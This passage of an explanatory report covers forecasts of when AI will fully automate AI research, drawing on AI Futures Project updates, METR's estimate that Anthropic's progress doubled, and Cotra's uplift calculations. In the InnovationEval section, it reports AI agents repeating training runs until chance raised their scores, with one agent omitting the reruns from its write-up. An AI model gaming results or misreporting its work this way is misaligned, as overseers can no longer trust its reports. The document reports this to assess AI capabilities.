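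The 2026 forecasts define the superhuman AI researcher in a similar way: a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is close to parity for research as a whole, except that the human team is stronger. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AI that handles all the coding for a leading AI project and matches a top human team at choosing directions, designing experiments and interpreting results.

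*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) describes such a system as fully automating AI research. But a company whose AIs beat the best human team could still fail Cotra's firing test, so a forecast of when AIs will beat that team is not necessarily a forecast of when a company will pass the test.

### Forecasting from uplift

In April 2026 the authors moved their dates earlier because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one.

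By August they wanted a different main input. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity they extend is uplift minus 1. Their simple version needs three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's central guesses were:

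- uplift is 2 now, so uplift minus 1 is 1;
- uplift minus 1 doubles every five months;
- Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, so uplift minus 1 must reach 19.

Going from 1 to 19 takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The date does not depend too heavily on any one guess. Requiring an uplift of 32, the central value in the full model, delays it by about four months, and starting from an uplift of 1.2 delays it by a year. An uplift of 1.2 was the top of the range in a METR study of programmers, though METR thought the study understated the benefit because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

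The growth rate has the weakest support. In surveys at Anthropic, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later model was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues. But the 1.25 is a median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 is an average from a different survey. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

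The group combined uplift with two other inputs, the time horizon and the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the central guesses for all three himself, and the group acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

| Median date for Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
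| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's August median is six months earlier than the date from the simple calculation, partly because uplift grows somewhat faster than exponentially in the full model. Lifland was much less certain and gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after October 2070. Both August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically possible.

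Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also checked their original scenario against events. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, their estimate was 70 to 90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

### The November 2026 update

Three months later they changed their forecasts again and made the superhuman AI researcher their main target. The biggest reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at nearly twice its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times faster. The *AI 2027* scenario does not reach that speed until about April 2027, so by this measure real progress had gone from behind the scenario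 to five months ahead of it.

In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They estimated the date in several ways.

| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times faster in November 2026 | February 2027 |
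| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of measured AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's record of how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extending employees' own estimates of labour uplift | mid 2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. On the other hand, several of them leave out further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research. The February date moves later if the model must also match a much smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026.

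METR's estimate also counted against the AI Futures Model. In August even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. The model's developers looked for wrong inputs and structural flaws but reached no firm conclusion. One of their main suspicions concerned how the model treats coding by AI that falls just short of Automated Coder. In the typical run that matches METR's estimate, AI has the research judgement of a median human researcher by September 2026, so the model may have erred by placing good judgement too far in the future.

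The 1.7 may also be too high. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that Anthropic probably gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. Using a model of Greenblatt's, he calculates that twice the expected computing power would make progress 1.24 times faster even if AI's help did not change. He also objects to the forecast of a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. He argues that faster AI research is evidence that AI research can be automated, but not that the resulting AI will quickly master fields where data are harder to collect.

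The forecast date depends heavily on how quickly AI's judgement improves. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapted the November model so that one kind of judgement, telling whether a good test score reflects real value, improves only a sixth as fast as the rest. In that version, AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 when both kinds improve equally fast.

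Deliberate delay would have a smaller effect, at least in the forms now under discussion. Lifland estimated in December that a rule against using new models for AI research in their first 60 to 90 days would postpone the superhuman AI researcher by about two months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took a position between the forecasters and their critics. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, and said that without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

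## What measurements at AI companies say about the milestone

Cotra's firing test is hypothetical, so outsiders have to use indirect evidence to judge how far off full automation is. By late 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI, but AI agents still did research badly when left to work by themselves.

### Surveys, code counts and experiments

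Labour uplift is hard to measure partly because people mean different things by it. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt used a strict definition, under which a fourfold uplift means the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having no AI but technical staff who did all their work, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. In April 2026 he thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level.

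Anthropic's staff gave higher numbers, but such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report and found problems with its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. METR's earlier research also showed how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Code output can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, argued that the figure still implies a large uplift. If the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, all the standard economic models he used give an uplift above 2x from coding agents alone.

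A controlled experiment would be better, but such experiments have become hard to run. METR's first trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in early 2025. METR began a second trial that August. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) judged its results unreliable because so many developers had declined to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour and could not properly time people who ran several agents at once.

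METR has since compared a newer AI, Fable 5, with an older one, Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants used one of the two models and had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This comes on top of whatever help Opus 4.6 already gave. But the pilot covered only one task, and AI is strongest at tasks like this one that have an objective score.

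### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Another approach is to look at the results of the research. If AI is helping a company's researchers a great deal, the company's models should improve faster than they used to. Anthropic invited METR to check this while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

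According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

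The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Todd guessed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before October 2025 and since then.

| METR's estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
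|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or nearly two years' worth in one year. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest internal models, which the public has not seen. He also recalled that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

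The figure of 1.4 is a reason for caution. METR said it may have arisen because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for further gains to show. All the tests use well-specified tasks, so a doubled pace on the index need not mean a doubled pace in messier work.

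METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives about 0.7, so AI would be making progress about 1.7 times as fast, the number the AI Futures Project used in its November forecasts.

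Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and, as Cotra pointed out, METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Critics can therefore use public benchmark scores to dispute the 1.9 figure, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

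Two details also matter for that trust. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If overall progress has doubled because of AI, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. The day after METR published its assessment, Cotra calculated how much faster they would have to be working. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

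Cotra's calculation uses effective compute, which grows through larger training runs and better software. If training runs grow no faster than before, all the extra progress must come from software. If software used to account for a share s of the growth, it must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast as before for effective compute to grow twice as fast. Software must therefore improve three times as fast if its share was half, and 2.5 times as fast if its share was two thirds. Cotra put the figure at 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

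Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so that

rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup, so making software progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find, since faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for this by hiring and buying more compute. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to maintain the new speed of progress. Because this has gone on for several months, she guessed that the uplift needed today might be about 10, though she thought it could easily be much higher or lower.

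An uplift of 10 is a larger gain than having ten times as many staff, because ten people rarely do ten times as much valuable work as one. Cotra compared such an uplift to researchers working in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside.

Anthropic employees informally report an uplift of about 12, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her estimate. The match adds only a little support, since METR had already found reasons to distrust such reports. Cotra's estimate also depends on how much weight labour and compute each get. Greenblatt has used a model that gives labour slightly more weight than compute, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5. In that model, her range of 4 to 9 becomes about 3.5 to 7.4. It would fall much further if Anthropic's researchers had also received more chips.

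### How much was research compute

Karthik Tadepalli argued in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that counting extra R&D compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Tadepalli thinks higher researcher productivity probably contributed to this extra compute, because more productive researchers can use more chips.

He used Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes labour K times more productive and the company also multiplies its research compute by K. Progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times faster, and on a log scale labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, applies this split to METR's 80% and attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute,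 leaving 20% unexplained.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this, because a company can give its researchers more chips for experiments without making its largest training runs grow faster. One researcher METR interviewed described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests extra chips would have been useful.

The weakness of Tadepalli's split is that it comes from a model of what a sensible company would do rather than a record of what Anthropic did. The model assumes that each additional chip costs the company as much as the last, but the cost could rise if the company has to take chips from training or from paying customers. Tadepalli calculated that AI's share would return to 80% only if the cost rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of research compute. He thought it implausible that Anthropic had been slow to move its chips, because AI companies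 constantly monitor how they divide their compute.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be counting the same gains differently. Tadepalli suggested that METR might have credited AI with the benefits of the extra compute, since the compute became worth using only once AI could write the experiments. That is a reasonable way to describe the past, because neither gain would have happened without AI. The difference matters more for a forecast, because a company can deploy a better model more easily than it can keep multiplying its research chips. It also matters for Cotra's calculation, because if research compute rose in step with labour, making software progress 2 to 3 times faster would need an uplift of only 2 to 3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

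### Earlier automation without a certain explosion

Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that METR's assessment was strong evidence that AI would fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, because AI was already better at the work than he had realised and was improving faster. He considered it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating with a fixed stock of chips.

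He reasons through a feedback loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort and so produces more capable AI. He became much more confident in the link from capability to labour, because a moderate rise in capability had brought a large rise in the amount of useful work AI could do. He became slightly more confident that research effort leads to more capable AI, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had made improvements easier to find, which accounted for some recent progress.

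Compute could limit how much extra labour adds to total effort. Davidson thought a speed-up of about two times ruled out the strictest views, on which extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra chips. He still thought compute might become a bottleneck later, which he had always found more plausible. He also left open the problem of algorithms that help only at larger scales. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

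In arguing against the strict view, Davidson assumes that labour sped up and compute did not. If Tadepalli is right about research compute, the doubling is weaker evidence about what labour can do alone. A company could still automate its research early by buying chips along the way, so the objection weakens Davidson's first conclusion less than his second.

### AI doing research alone

Tests in which the AI works without human help are closer to Cotra's firing test. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one that Epoch AI built, called InnovationEval. In this test, an AI agent must invent a training technique as good as one that researchers recently published and the agent has not seen. The published technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had to think of ideas, program them, run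 the experiments and decide what to try next.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours, enough for thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and no internet access. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods it had access to. Epoch lowered the figure to 15% after accounting for how much the technique slowed training and counting only the part that fell within the task.

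Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up. A company using such agents would need people to check all of the agents' work, which would offset some of the time saved.

Agents had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it. GPT-6 Astra had apparently memorised the SDPO paper during training and got the highest score by partly reimplementing the method, but still fell short of the original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but said models were doing much better than they would have a year earlier. The test covers only one invention,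 so it can't show how often agents would succeed across the range of problems a company works on.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that capabilities kept growing exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker on those that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

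These failures are compatible with a large speed-up at Anthropic, because employees there can choose the problems, reject bad results and leave the rest to AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Researchers at the company told METR that they saw "signs of life" suggesting this could change soon.

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much of its research AI does, and it describes the method in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic plans to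 let outside evaluators verify such figures.

The 26% is hard to translate into speed. By Davidson's 2023 rule, automating 26% of tasks would multiply output by about 1.4 to 2.5. Cotra's uplift of 4 to 10 would therefore require Claude to help a great deal with the other 74%. That is possible, since Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, including code for projects that people lead. The share also doesn't measure how important each piece of work was. If Claude led three quarters of the projects but people kept the decisions that all the projects depended on, the company might still come to a halt without those people.

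### Anthropic's threshold and the firing test

Anthropic's safety policy has its own milestone, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company reaches it when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic told investors in its share sale documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

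Anthropic was already close to a twofold speed-up in the summer. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company's August risk report put the speed-up at less than two times, with lower confidence than before because its tests were saturating. The private version of the report was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

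Whether Anthropic has crossed the later threshold depends on how strictly one reads the requirement about AI. With METR's central figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times faster. With Tadepalli's 44%, the same calculation gives 1.4 times, and much of the remaining speedup would come from compute, which the policy specifically treats separately.

A company can cross this threshold long before it passes Cotra's firing test. AI doubled the yearly progress of the hypothetical company that had not yet reached adequacy, from 10 units to 20, but its AIs would have made no progress alone. In the earlier notation, Anthropic's threshold concerns T/H, the pace with AI divided by the pace of people alone, while the firing test concerns A/T, the share of the current pace the AIs could keep up without people. Measurements of uplift and of overall progress can show that T/H is rising without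 revealing A.

A company could also pass the firing test when AI has sped it up only modestly. Suppose people alone make 10 units, people and AIs together make 15 because compute is scarce, and AIs alone make 12. AI has made the company 1.5 times faster, and firing everyone would slow it by only 20%, so it would pass.
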